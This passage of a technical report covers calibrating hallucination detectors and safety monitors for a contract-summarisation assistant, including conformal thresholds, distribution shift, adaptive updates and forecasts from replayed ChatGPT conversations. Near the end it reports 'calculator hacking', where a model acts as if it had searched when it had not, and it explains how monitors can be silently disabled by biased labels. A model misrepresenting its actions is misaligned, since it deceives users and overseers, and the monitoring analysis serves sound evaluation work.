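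A high AUROC on the firm's own traffic would still not show that the threshold was right, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the detector gives every response about a long contract a score 0.2 lower than it would give a similar response about a short document. The old threshold of 0.6 now works as 0.8 did before, so sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If the scores rose by 0.2 instead, the false-positive rate would go from 0.10 to 0.25. The AUROC would stay at 0.90 in both cases, although the firm would see a sudden change in the number of alarms.

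Rathmayr and colleagues report a threshold that worked well on a whole test set but poorly on part of it. Their best single detector had an AUROC of 0.894 on the RAGTruth test set, where 35% of responses are hallucinated. A threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 0.76, almost the best any threshold could achieve. For the responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, about 10% of which are hallucinated, the same threshold gave an F1 of 0.40.

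Most of that drop probably comes from prevalence. If the threshold caught 80% of hallucinations overall, the lower prevalence alone would reduce F1 to about 0.49. The detector also ranked the GPT models' responses less well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82. Pooling had raised its AUROC, which averaged 0.857 when the six models were taken separately. A firm whose assistant hallucinates about as often as GPT-4 did could not have predicted this drop from the pooled AUROC or F1.

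## Conformal guarantees on data unlike the traffic

Conformal calibration sets a detector's threshold so that errors stay within a chosen limit, such as flagging at most 5% of clean responses. The limit holds for any detector, even a bad one, and needs only a few hundred labelled examples. But it depends on the calibration data and the new data being exchangeable, and a firm that calibrates on a benchmark will usually break that assumption when it applies the threshold to its own contracts.

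### The 190th score

The standard version, split conformal calibration, keeps the calibration examples separate from the data used to train the detector. To flag at most 5% of clean responses, a firm would take four steps:

1. Collect *n* = 199 clean responses and score them with the finished detector.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error target. Here *k* = 200 × 0.95 = 190.
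4. Take the 190th score as the threshold and flag every later response that scores higher.

This works because the clean responses are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. If a new clean response is ranked by score with the 199, and there are no ties, it is therefore equally likely to take any of the 200 places. The detector flags it only if its score is higher than at least 190 of the others, which puts it in the top ten. Its chance of landing there is 10/200, or 5%. Ties can only lower that chance.

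The proof uses exchangeability only to make all the places equally likely. If clean summaries of the firm's contracts tend to score higher than the benchmark's clean responses, the top places become more likely and the 5% limit no longer follows.

Examples are exchangeable if they are drawn at random from the same population and labelled by the same procedure. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) also requires the detector and the other design choices to be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration examples. A firm that tried five detectors on its calibration set and kept the best would lose the formal guarantee.

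The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the firm might have drawn. With one particular set of 199 examples, the true false-positive rate has about a 95% chance of being between 2.4% and 8.4%. With fewer than 19 examples, the method can't set a 5% limit, because *k* would be larger than *n*.

A valid limit on false positives can also make a detector miss much of what it should catch. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calibrated three detectors of phishing and spam on 2,000 legitimate emails, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. All three stayed below the target on other emails from the same collections. But GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so few thresholds were available, and the one that met the target flagged just 0.1% of legitimate emails. It caught 56% of the phishing and spam, compared with 89% for an ordinary threshold with a false-positive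 rate of 1.5%. Language-model judges of hallucinations often give similarly coarse scores.

### Clean examples or hallucinated ones

Calibrating on clean responses limits false alarms but not misses. To limit misses, the firm has to calibrate on hallucinated responses, though the resulting threshold doesn't limit false alarms. With 199 hallucinated responses and a 5% target, it would flag everything that scored at least as high as the 10th lowest. The detector would then miss a new hallucinated response only if its score was among the ten lowest of the 200, counting the new one, which again has a probability of at most 5%.

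Because the firm calibrates on only one class of response, either limit still holds when only prevalence changes, but not when the responses within that class change. For example, planted errors that score higher than the assistant's own mistakes would put the threshold too high, and a new type of document can raise the scores of clean responses and cause more false alarms.

Some methods calibrate on clean and hallucinated responses together and limit the share of all responses that contain a missed error. That share is prevalence multiplied by the miss rate, so it rises with prevalence. If a detector misses half of the errors, 5% of responses contain a missed error when prevalence is 10%, and 15% do when prevalence is 30%. Two guarantees of "5% risk" can therefore allow different miss rates.

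### How far the error rate can rise

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. If this distance is ε between the benchmark's clean responses and those in traffic, then, as Bista and colleagues state for emails,

false-positive rate in traffic ≤ α + ε.

This is because being flagged is an event, so its probability can't differ by more than ε between the two distributions. The same bound applies to misses when the firm calibrates on hallucinated responses.

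The table below takes the clean responses from the invented detector at the beginning of the report and compares them with invented traffic.

| Detector score | Clean benchmark responses | Clean responses in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 7.5% | 10% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 50% | 40% |

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the columns: (7.5 + 2.5 + 0 + 0 + 10) / 2 = 10 percentage points. With a threshold of 0.8, the false-positive rate was 2.5% on the benchmark, so the bound for traffic is 12.5%. The actual rate in traffic is 10%.

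The bound helps explain the risk but is less useful for measuring it, because estimating ε takes labelled responses from the traffic, and a firm with enough of those could calibrate on them directly. The distance between the texts is no substitute. It is often close to its maximum of 1, as with contracts and chapters of novels, which are easy to tell apart. At ε = 1 the bound allows an error rate of 105%, so it guarantees nothing. Even among emails, a simple classifier used by Bista and colleagues identified which collection a message came from with 97.7% accuracy. The distance between detector scores can be much smaller, since a detector may ignore most of the differences between a novel and a contract. A threshold may therefore work on documents very different from those used to calibrate it, but the theory gives the firm no reason to expect this.

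### What an average hides

Suppose a detector misses 1% of the hallucinated responses about short documents and 21% of those about long ones. If a fifth of the hallucinated responses in the benchmark are about long documents, the overall miss rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%,

which meets a 5% target. If 70% of those in the firm's traffic are about long documents, it becomes

0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 21% = 15%.

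The detector performs the same as before on each kind of document. Even on the benchmark, where the guarantee holds, readers of long documents had much less protection than the 5% suggests.

Cheung and colleagues found a milder version of this in their results. Their method, CROP, checks step-by-step solutions to maths problems. It gives each step a risk score and keeps the solution up to the first step that scores above a threshold. An error means that the kept part contains a wrong step. With a target error rate of 5%, the actual rate was 2.8% for solutions of two to five steps, 4.8% for six to nine, and 9.7% for ten or more.

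### Carrying a threshold to another task

The same paper tested calibration on data from the wrong task. The researchers trained the risk scorer and set the threshold on arithmetic expressions, then applied both to GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The error rate was 14.8%, almost three times the 5% target. When they swapped the two tasks, it was 5.1%.

CROP's guarantee covers all solutions, including those without mistakes, so the second result may be less of a success than it looks. The published counts imply that 8.3% of the arithmetic solutions and 21% of the word-problem solutions contain a wrong step. Dividing the share of all solutions in which the check let a wrong step through by these figures gives the share among flawed solutions.

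| Calibrated on | Used on | Error rate among all solutions | Error rate among flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 4.3% | 52% |
| Arithmetic | Word problems | 14.8% | 70% |
| Word problems | Word problems | 5.1% | 24% |
| Word problems | Arithmetic | 5.1% | 61% |

The comparison is approximate because the scorers may differ between rows, but the threshold from the word problems seems to have worked much worse on arithmetic. The overall rate stayed near 5% only because arithmetic solutions contain fewer mistakes. Much of the 14.8% is likewise explained by word-problem solutions containing more mistakes. If the arithmetic threshold had let through the same 52% of flawed word-problem solutions, the overall rate would still have risen to about 11%. The experiment can't separate the effect of a bad threshold from that of a bad scorer, since both came from the same source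 task.

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tested conformal factuality, a method that deletes claims from a response until, with a chosen probability, everything left is true. For each calibration response, the method finds the lowest cut-off that would remove every false claim, then takes a quantile of those cut-offs, as in the four steps above. The paper compared two calibration sets for responses written by Qwen3-4B and other small models. One had 50 human-annotated examples written by GPT-4, and the other had 50 queries answered by the model under test.

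With the GPT-4 examples, the share of responses free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The shortfall was largest on competition maths problems. Some detectors stayed on target for Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they behaved differently with other models. The source of the labels changed along with the source of the text, because a language model labelled the matched set. Even with matched data, at a 10% target, the true error rate would typically vary by chance by about four points from one set of 50 examples to another.

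The team then replaced some of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones written by a language model. Factuality fell sharply as the share of planted claims rose from 10% to 50%. When a quarter of the test claims were planted, adding enough planted claims to the calibration set brought factuality back to the target, but the filter left many more responses empty. The usual measure counts an empty response as factual, so a filter can meet its target by deleting every claim.

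### When the guarantee holds and the detector is useless

A detector can also meet a limit on misses by flagging everything. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) calibrated a detector on hallucinated examples from four collections, aiming to catch 95% of hallucinations in each. The detector combined three measures of how closely a response matches its source, based on text embeddings and an entailment model.

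| Collection | Where the errors came from | Hallucinations caught | Clean responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | Wrong answers that GPT-3.5 wrote on request | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models answering normally | 94.5% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

The detector roughly met its target every time, but on HaluEval it flagged every clean response. Sinha presents HaluEval as a test on real hallucinations, but its errors are planted, so the RAGTruth result is better evidence about naturally occurring ones. The WikiBio figure is weak evidence because only about 19 of the 238 texts are clean.

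Sinha recalibrated for each collection, so the table doesn't show how a threshold set on one would perform on another, but the published scores allow an estimate. The threshold was 0.474 for the swapped answers and 0.060 for HaluEval, where hallucinated responses averaged 0.332 with a standard deviation of 0.14. If those scores were roughly normally distributed, a firm that used the 0.474 threshold on HaluEval would miss about 84% of the hallucinations instead of 5%.

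Recalibration would restore the limit on misses, but it can't make a detector distinguish hallucinations from clean responses it scores alike. GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, caught 67% of the HaluEval hallucinations and flagged only 7% of the clean responses. With its threshold raised to catch the same share of hallucinations, the similarity detector would have flagged about 78% of the clean responses.

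### CARE and its assumptions

Conformal calibration works much better when the calibration examples come from the same place as the traffic. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used it to flag unsupported sentences in medical summaries, so that a clinician can check those sentences and keep the rest of the draft. (CARE also points out important sentences in the source that the summary left out, with a separate guarantee.)

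GPT-5 first labels every sentence in the calibration summaries as supported or not. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then rates each sentence five times, and the average rating is its support score from 0 to 1. CARE flags sentences with a score at or below a threshold λ. A document counts as a failure if even one hallucinated sentence goes unflagged. With *n* calibration documents, CARE chooses the smallest λ for which

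(number of failures + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 350 documents and a target of 15%, that allows 51 failures. The proof is essentially the same ranking argument as before.

The researchers tested CARE on five collections, including doctor-patient conversations, radiology reports and hospital discharge records. They split each collection at random into calibration and test documents 100 times. Average failure rates were between 5.7% and 12.8%, and CARE flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences. With a standard threshold of 0.5 and no calibration, the failure rate exceeded the 15% target in five of seven cases. With a weaker judge, Qwen3.5-4B, CARE could meet the target only by flagging every sentence.

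Bedi and colleagues assume that calibration and later documents are independent draws from the same population, though the hallucination guarantee requires only exchangeability. They also state that the limit holds on average, not necessarily for a single document or subgroup, and that it applies to hallucinations as GPT-5 labels them. Because the limit covers all documents, it depends on how many summaries contain hallucinations.

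Failure rates depend heavily on the labels used for calibration. In 15 of the conversations, GPT-5 found on average only 48% of the sentences that either of two clinicians considered hallucinated. When the researchers deleted half of the hallucination labels at random before calibrating, failure rates rose to between 17% and 26%. In a harsher test, they deleted labels from sentences that GPT-5-mini also rated as supported, and the rate reached 27% on the discharge records. The two models come from the same family, so they may well share these mistakes. A direct check across 46 documents was more encouraging. CARE flagged 73 of the 83 hallucinated sentences that the clinicians marked, counting each clinician's labels separately, but most of those documents had also been in the calibration set.

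The researchers then deliberately broke the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on the shorter documents in each collection and testing on the longer ones. On the discharge records, which average 359 sentences, the failure rate rose from 12.7% with a random split to 17.5%. It stayed below 15% on the other four collections. They tested transfer between collections only for omissions, where 19 of 20 transfers met the target. CARE's failure rate for omissions is normally 2% to 10%, well below the target, so it could rise in a new collection and still meet the target. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the hallucination threshold would transfer.

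### Allowing for a different mix of documents

A firm that knows which groups matter can calibrate each one separately. If it sets one threshold for short documents and another for long ones, each limiting misses to 5%, the overall miss rate stays within 5% whatever the mix. Cheung and colleagues point out that the firm has to define the groups in advance, be able to recognise them in deployment, and have enough labelled examples of each. The last condition is hard to meet when the limit is on misses, because the examples must be hallucinated responses. If 5% of responses are hallucinated, finding 199 such examples means labelling about 4,000 responses for each group.

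Other methods keep the calibration data together but give more weight to examples that resemble the traffic. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that the traffic is a new mixture of known groups, with an unknown share λ*ₖ* from group *k*. A classifier estimates those shares from the traffic, without needing any hallucination labels. Applied to clean responses, their method sets the threshold at the lowest score *q* for which

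sum over groups of λ*ₖ* × *mₖ*(*q*) / (*nₖ* + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where *nₖ* is the number of calibration examples in group *k* and *mₖ*(*q*) is the number of those that score *q* or less.

For example, a firm might have 199 clean responses about short documents and 199 about long ones, while 70% of its clean traffic is about long documents. If all the short-document scores are below *q*, at least 187 of the long-document scores must be at or below *q* to meet a 5% target. The average false-positive rate is then at most 5%, but the rate on long documents could still be 6.5%. Weighting corrects the average for the new mix but doesn't guarantee the rate for each group.

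The methods differ in what the firm has to know:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A separate threshold for each group | The group of every response, and enough labels in each group |
| Weighting by likelihood ratio | How much more common each kind of input is in traffic than in the calibration set |
| Weighting by estimated group shares | The group of every calibration example, and a classifier whose estimated shares are right on average for the traffic |
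| Weighting by similarity | A numerical representation that places texts from the same group close together |

The last method needs no group labels, but it has no proof for this use. Wang and colleagues tried it on answers by Llama 3 8B to trivia questions and GSM8K problems, where "hallucination" meant a wrong answer. They calibrated on an even mixture of the two and tested 100 other mixtures. The share of wrong answers caught varied less across mixtures than with ordinary calibration. But trivia and maths problems are easy to tell apart, and two kinds of contract could be much harder.

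Weighting also can't supply missing examples, such as contracts when a benchmark contains only novels and news articles. Methods that adjust the threshold over time don't need matching calibration examples, but they do need feedback about errors in the traffic.

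## Turning a benchmark into a simulated stream

To test a method that adjusts its threshold over time, researchers need a long sequence of labelled responses. Labelled records of real traffic are scarce, so many researchers build a sequence from a benchmark:

1. Pool labelled items from one or more datasets.
2. Shuffle the pool and treat each item's place in it as a moment in time.
3. To imitate a change, switch to a second dataset partway through, or mix the two in changing proportions.
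4. Give the method one item at a time, record its decision, and reveal the label before the next item.

The resulting benchmark-derived stream is inexpensive to build, anyone can rerun it, and its makers know exactly when the change happened. But randomly shuffling the items makes them exchangeable, even if they weren't before. If a split conformal threshold keeps to its 5% limit on a shuffled stream, that confirms the mathematics and the code, but it is no evidence that this month's contracts are exchangeable with next month's.

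### How three studies built their streams

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) tests a system called ExAUL, which either answers a question or replies "I don't know". It adjusts a confidence threshold to keep wrong answers below a target share of the answers it gives. Most of the streams had 30,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of short factual questions. In different runs, the researchers put one collection after the other, alternated blocks from each, or steadily raised the share of one. GPT-5.4-nano marked the answers, and it agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of about 4,300. The 8% disagreement is similar in size to the targets of 5% or 10%, so the marking is only a rough check on whether the system met them.

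The target also applies only to the stream as a whole. When 80% of the questions came from Natural Questions, the harder collection, GPT-5.4's error rate was 13.8% against a target of 10%. Across the mixtures, about 16% to 21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. With the published settings, the formal guarantee allows an error rate about 7.5 points above the target after 30,000 questions (at 95% confidence, if the system never abstains).

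In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) replayed stored scores that a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had given to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Their system returns a set of possible answers, which counts as a miss if it lacks the right one. After 500 questions, each stream switched to a single subject, such as history. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 streams where a separate audit had found the switch harmful, and in none of the 222 with a harmless switch or no switch. The streams drew on the same pools of questions and scores, so the 210 successes are far from independent. The guarantee also excludes open-ended text such as contract summaries.

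*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) uses a stream of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones from another collection. A monitor compares the classifier's recent scores with its earlier ones, which requires no labels. In 87% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream without a switch. Leong points out that this measures the detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy.

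One of Leong's conditions was meant to hide harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the code kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, so 200 of the 300 examples contained nothing harmful. The monitor still raised alarms, on average 25 to 47 prompts after the switch, depending on the classifier, because it was reacting to a new kind of text. A stream that switches from news articles to chapters of novels could produce equally quick alarms even if the detector worked just as well on both. On more varied traffic, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor.

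Some papers use "stream" in a different sense. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use it for the steps of a single solution or the turns of a single conversation. They try to stop the solution or conversation early if it is going wrong. They assume that the calibration examples are exchangeable with later ones, so their results don't show whether a threshold keeps working from one month to the next.

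### What shuffling removes

Xie (2026) explains in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed traffic is rarely exchangeable because users adapt to earlier responses, the documents that a system searches change, and companies update their models. A shuffled benchmark doesn't include these changes.

Shuffling also breaks up repetition. A firm may summarise the same contract after every amendment, and if its assistant misreads a defined term once, it may do so each time. Shuffling would scatter these errors, which occur in a run in real traffic. Change is also usually more gradual in real traffic. For example, a new contract template might spread through a firm's work over a year. The steadily changing mixture in the ExAUL experiments comes closest to this, although every question still belongs to one of two fixed collections.

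People also react to a system. Clients who get a refusal may rephrase the question, and lawyers who trust the summaries may start uploading harder contracts. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce some of these reactions by having GPT-5.4-mini play a user who asked up to ten questions about a passage before moving on. After 15,000 questions, ExAUL's error rate was about 11% against a target of 10%, compared with 19% for a system that always answered. But a language model playing a user may not react as a client would.

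Stored responses also leave out changes to the model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing only the temperature or the numerical precision could change the scores enough to undermine calibration. Replacing the model can undermine it more. When Dubey and Huo switched to a smaller model but calibrated on the old model's scores, the miss rate was 16.4% against a target of 10%. Calibrating on data from the new model brought it down to 9.9%.

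If a judge supplies the labels, a falling score may mean that the assistant got worse or that the judge got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items. The assistant can't affect those scores, so any shift in them must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method identified a judge change in all 60 runs. A public benchmark could serve as this fixed set because it never changes, but it would miss a change that affects only the judge's verdicts on long contracts.

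### Adjusting the threshold after each label

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference in 2021 for data that change over time. Suppose the contract firm wants to flag 10% of clean summaries. At step *t*, it sets the threshold so that a share α*ₜ* of its earlier clean scores lie above it. When the next clean summary gets its label, err*ₜ* is 1 if the detector flagged the summary and 0 if it didn't, and the firm updates the share:

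α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

Here α is the target, 0.1, and γ is the step size, 0.02. Each false alarm lowers α*ₜ* by 0.018, which raises the threshold, and each clean summary that passes unflagged raises α*ₜ* by 0.002. Nine unflagged clean summaries therefore offset one false alarm, which is the ratio the firm wants.

Adding up *T* updates gives

average error − α = (α₁ − α*_T*₊₁) / (γ*T*).

The level α*ₜ* can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. At 0 or below, the detector flags nothing, so no false alarms occur and the level rises. At 1 or above, it flags everything and the level falls. Allowing for one step beyond either end,

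|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*).

For 1,000 labelled steps, a step size of 0.02 and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is (0.9 + 0.02) / (0.02 × 1,000) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. Most of that margin allows for a false-positive rate that is too low, which is harmless. The equation before the bound shows that the rate can be at most 0.6 points too high over the first 1,000 steps, because the level starts close to its minimum. Over a later 1,000 steps that start with the level near its maximum, the rate could be about five points too high.

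The bound does not assume exchangeability and holds for any sequence of scores, even those from a useless detector. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold fluctuate more. At γ = 0.1, the bound is one percentage point, but a single false alarm lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.01.

Only labelled responses count as steps, and in a simulated stream every response is labelled. But if the firm's lawyers check a random 2% of the traffic, they need 50,000 clean summaries to get 1,000 labelled ones, which takes more than four years at 1,000 summaries a month. Even then, the bound covers only the checked summaries, and extending it to the other 98% depends on the sample being random.

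Besanson (2026), in *Green SARC*, tested the method on a change in length, but to predict the cost of AI agents rather than hallucination. Besanson used the length of a conversation so far to forecast how many tokens the next response would use, then added a margin meant to cover the true number 90% of the time. A margin set on short ChatGPT conversations covered the true number 98.8% of the time on long ones. An agent with that margin would stay within budget but turn down work the budget allowed. Adaptive updates with a step size of 0.02 brought coverage back to 90.0%.

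This is close to the best case for adaptation because the true cost of every response is known for free as soon as the response ends, whereas a lawyer may need an hour to label a response for hallucinations.

### Late labels, and labels only for flagged responses

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that correct labels may arrive late or never, so teams depend on substitutes such as judge scores and shifts in the input data. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated late labels for a classifier that was getting worse. The monitor raised an alarm soon after the decline began when labels were instant, several steps later when they were a week late, and never when they were a month late. The simulation covered only about 33 days, so hardly any of the month-late labels had arrived by the end, but a real decline could do plenty of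 harm in that time.

A worse problem arises when lawyers check only the flagged summaries, as they naturally would with an alarm. In the firm's original example, 160 of the month's 240 flags are correct and 40 hallucinated summaries go unflagged, so the lawyers see a hallucination rate of 67% instead of the true 20%. Suppose the assistant then starts making a new kind of error that gets low scores, and the missed hallucinations rise from 40 to 120. The lawyers' records would not change, because they would still see 240 flags, two-thirds of them correct.

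Feeding these labels to the adaptive rule can disable the detector. The lawyers see only flagged summaries, so every clean summary they see is a false alarm. Each false alarm lowers the level by 0.018, so six of them take it from 0.1 to −0.008. The detector then flags nothing, the lawyers check nothing, and with no new labels the level never recovers. Adapting the threshold to limit misses would fail similarly. Every hallucinated summary the lawyers see is one the detector caught, so the recorded miss rate is zero and the rule keeps raising the threshold.

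ExAUL has the reverse problem, since users can rate the answers it gives but not those it withholds. It therefore draws its threshold partly at random, so it sometimes answers questions it would normally decline and gets feedback on them. Similarly, the firm could check a random sample of unflagged summaries. If the lawyers checked 38 of the original 760, they would find two missed hallucinations on average, each representing 20 in the full set.

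### Alarms that people can check every day

A team that monitors error rates will usually check them more than once, but an ordinary statistical test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single check at a time fixed in advance. With 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. In Li's experiment, a common procedure that repeats the test on a rolling window after every new observation raised false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

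An anytime-valid monitor keeps its false-alarm limit however often people look and whenever they decide to stop. One way to build such a monitor is to imagine a gambler who bets that more than 10% of summaries contain a hallucination. The gambler starts with one pound. Each time a lawyer checks a summary, the money doubles if the summary is hallucinated and falls by a ninth if it is clean. At a hallucination rate of exactly 10%, the expected result of each bet is

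0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the gambler makes no profit on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever having £20 to 1 in 20. If the alarm goes off at £20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the system.

If the rate rose to 20%, the gambler would typically reach £20 after about 70 checked summaries, out of 3,500 in all if the lawyers check 2%. A rise to 12% is much harder to detect. This bet would lose money at that rate, and even the best fixed bet would need about 1,400 checked summaries, out of 70,000 in all. A long good period before the rate rises would also drain the gambler's money. Dubey and Huo therefore adjust the bets as results come in and combine gamblers who start at different times.

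The method doesn't require the data to be independent or to stay the same. But it has other assumptions:

- The firm must fix each bet before anyone knows the label.
- The labels must be right.
- When nothing is wrong, the chance of a hallucination must stay at or below 10% given everything that has happened so far, and not just on average.

Repeated documents can break the last condition. Five hallucinated summaries in a row turn £1 into £32. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 10%, a particular run of five has a probability of 1 in 100,000. But one misread contract would be enough to produce such a run if the assistant summarised it again after each of four amendments.

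A firm can leave some summaries unchecked, or check them late, if it follows certain rules. Dubey and Huo place no bet on a question that they decide in advance to leave unlabelled, and they allow late labels if the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. A firm would break the second rule if its lawyers took longer over bad summaries than good ones. It also can't label only flagged summaries, since they contain far more hallucinations than the traffic as a whole. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of human labels by adding machine-made ones, but they still need a few true labels, drawn at random, at every step. Their monitor tracks the average error since deployment, so a long period of low error hides a recent rise. If errors ran at 5% for 1,000 steps and then at 15%, the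 average would take another 1,000 steps to reach 10%.

The monitor also needs an allowed error rate. With 100 calibration questions and a target of 10%, one of Dubey and Huo's certificates could guarantee only a miss rate below 17.5%. The monitor tests against that figure, so by design it would not raise an alarm if the miss rate rose to 15%.

### Six answers to the same question

Benchmarks often contain several responses to one prompt. For example, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a part of RAGTruth that has 5,767 responses by six models to 989 questions. Several models may get the same confusing question wrong, and a detector may misjudge all the answers based on an oddly worded passage.

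These responses therefore carry less information than their number suggests. With *m* responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the results for the same prompt, *n* responses are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ were 0.2, the 5,767 responses would be worth about 2,900, and a margin of error that ignored this would be too narrow by a factor of 1.4. At ρ = 0.5, they would be worth about 1,700.

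Random splits also put answers to the same question in both the calibration and test sets. If a team shuffles the responses and uses half for calibration, a test response whose prompt has five other responses has a 97% chance of sharing that prompt with at least one calibration response. In a shuffled stream, five of every six responses come after another response to the same prompt. The test then measures how well a method works on new answers to questions already used in calibration or earlier in the stream, which may be easier than new questions about new documents.

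Besanson measured this kind of leak. Splitting the data by turn instead of by conversation raised the apparent coverage at a 95% target by 0.26 points. The increase is small, but a model that forecasts cost from length alone has little to memorise. A hallucination detector trained on the documents could gain more from such a leak.

The remedy is to keep all responses to a prompt on the same side of a split, and to use only one response per prompt in a stream. RAGTruth's questions then yield a stream of at most 989 steps, about as many as in the worked example of the adaptive bound.

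### Where simulated streams are useful

A simulated stream is useful for checking code because the right result is known in advance. On a shuffled stream with independent items, a threshold with a 5% target should flag about 5% of clean responses. If it flags 9% of several thousand, the code probably has a bug. Researchers can also break a rule on purpose to measure the effect. When Dubey and Huo set the allowed miss rate after seeing each outcome, false alarms rose to 15%, against a limit of 5%.

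Methods can be compared fairly when the time of each change is known, because an alarm's delay is measured from that time, which is seldom known in real traffic. Li ran several monitors on the same sequence and found that a carefully tuned classical detector kept false alarms within its limit but detected one real change of judge only 8% of the time. The repeated test in the same study would probably fail on real traffic too, because its failure comes from testing repeatedly and not from anything peculiar to the data.

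A firm could run its own detector on such a stream with 98% of the labels hidden, or with every label a month late, and find out cheaply whether a method still works under those conditions. But the firm can't learn from the stream how long the method will take to raise an alarm on its own contracts. That depends on how large the change is and how quickly it comes, and in a simulation the researcher chooses both.

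## Calibrating on real traffic

Instead of simulating a stream, a team can label some of its system's own responses. OpenAI ran the largest test of what real traffic can predict, replaying old ChatGPT conversations with new models to forecast how often those models would misbehave. The test hardly covers long documents, but its results matter to any team that wants to forecast an assistant's errors.

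### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe four steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have a judge, GPT-5 Thinking, check the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share it finds of each kind is the forecast.

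After the release, the same judge checks the new model's real responses. The team did this for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in hindsight, and revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release but before anyone had looked at the results.

The researchers compared the replay method with a set of hard prompts from real conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. Like many hallucination benchmarks, this set contains realistic requests selected because they cause errors. The comparison covered nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, or 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six failures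 were for extremist content, which no model produced on those prompts, so they could not predict a change.

The replay forecast was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). These included 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is of limited use because a team learns which rates changed only after the release.

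The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For fabricated facts, the replay predicted 127 per 100,000 and the real rate was 322. GPT-5.2's old rate of 268 was much closer to the real rate than the replay's prediction.

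OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. Most of the largest errors came from the replay set-up, not from changes in what people asked. Williams and colleagues showed this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which should have reproduced the real rates but often didn't. Without those discrepancies, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

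OpenAI has kept using the method, but it reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. A firm that changes its judge or labelling rules between audits has the same problem.

Rates also changed while the same model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, although the reverse was true of the categories that varied most. OpenAI was updating the models' instructions during these periods, so users' behaviour may not be the cause. A calibration set from one week in March may therefore not represent traffic in April.

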